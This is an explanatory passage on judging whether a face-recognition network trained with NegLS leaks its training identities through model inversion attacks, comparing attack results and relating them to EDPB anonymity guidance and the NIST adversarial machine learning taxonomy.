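Suppose an owner has trained a ResNet-152 with NegLS on FaceScrub and wants to know whether it is safe to release the weights. Published studies contain most of what a privacy assessor would need for a report. Each of the 530 classes is a person, and Smith, Torp and Breuer attacked 100 of them. Their attacker had the weights and a StyleGAN2 generator trained on FFHQ portraits, which show none of the people in FaceScrub.

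| Measurement | NegLS | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 91.1% | 94.3% |
| Standard Plug and Play, ordinary judge | 10.5% | 82.3% |
| Best Plug and Play, ordinary judge | 69.2% | 96.9% |
| Best Plug and Play, robust judge | 47.6% | 76.4% |
| Best IF-GMI, ordinary judge | 53.2% | 97.6% |
| Smallest average FaceNet distance, Plug and Play | 0.796 | 0.712 |
| Human raters | not tested | not tested |

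NegLS appears to remove 87% of the leakage when tested with the standard attack alone. With the strongest Plug and Play attack, the reduction is 29% according to the ordinary judge and 38% according to the robust one. An owner who ran only the standard attack would therefore greatly overestimate how much the defence helps.

The studies do not include a generator-only run for this network. The nearest substitute is the control by Ho and colleagues, in which Inception-v3 assigned fewer than 1% of random portraits to a randomly chosen person. Random faces could not produce 48 or 69%, so the attack clearly extracts something from the network, but this baseline does not rule out lookalikes.

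The two judges are also too similar, since they share a design and a set of private photographs. FaceNet provides some independent support. Gemini accepted 10.5% of the images in Ho and colleagues' test of NegLS, but that test used the standard attack on a ResNet-101, so the figure cannot replace a result for the adapted attack here.

A small human test would fill the gap. The assessor could ask raters to match one reconstruction of each of the 100 people to one of several photographs or to none. If the raters recognised 30, the true rate would probably lie between about 22 and 40%. That range is narrow enough to tell a minor leak from one that affects most people in the data.

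The assessor can report that someone with the network's weights and public portraits can produce images that two related classifiers assign to the right person, one 48% of the time and the other 69%. These results do not show how many of those people a viewer would recognise, but they give the owner no basis for calling the network private.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask

In the European Union, an inversion test can affect whether privacy law applies to a model. The General Data Protection Regulation covers only personal data, so a developer may claim that a trained model is anonymous and falls outside it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, advised them in Opinion 28/2024 to assess such claims case by case, because models trained on personal data are not always anonymous (EDPB, 2024).

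A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic means. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Both assessments must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used".

These two conditions roughly correspond to an attacker who has the weights and one who can only use the service. A defence such as noisy predictions could help against queries but not against direct extraction. The wording also makes it hard to rely on a single fixed attack. The adapted attacks of Smith, Torp and Breuer need only a different loss and learning rate, their code is public, and they fit on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor at default settings. An authority could reasonably regard such attacks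 as a means someone is likely to use.

An attack score measures how often an attack succeeds once someone with the necessary access has decided to run it. The likelihood that the EDPB describes also depends on who could obtain the model and what they could realistically do with it. Even so, a convincing reconstruction of a named person's face is strong evidence against a claim of anonymity, while a failed attack is only one piece of evidence in its favour.

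Slides that the EDPB (2025) secretariat prepared for a webinar with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describe that evidence in more detail. They list design measures, such as the choice of data sources, data minimisation, training methods and output controls. They also list internal or external audits, documentation, and tests of resistance to attacks including membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction. A developer therefore cannot rely on a low inversion score alone. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, written for privacy professionals, recommends that organisations set up a procedure for assessing anonymity and document the likelihood of extraction.

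In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) present the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, with a glossary. They intend it as a common language for later standards and practice guides on assessing and managing the security of AI systems. The taxonomy can help an assessor describe a test, but it does not supply a score below which a model is private.

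Consistent terms would still prevent some serious misreadings, such as confusing model inversion with gradient inversion. A developer who reports only that "inversion failed" may have tested an attacker who intercepts gradients during training. That test doesn't show what an attacker could recover by downloading the finished network.
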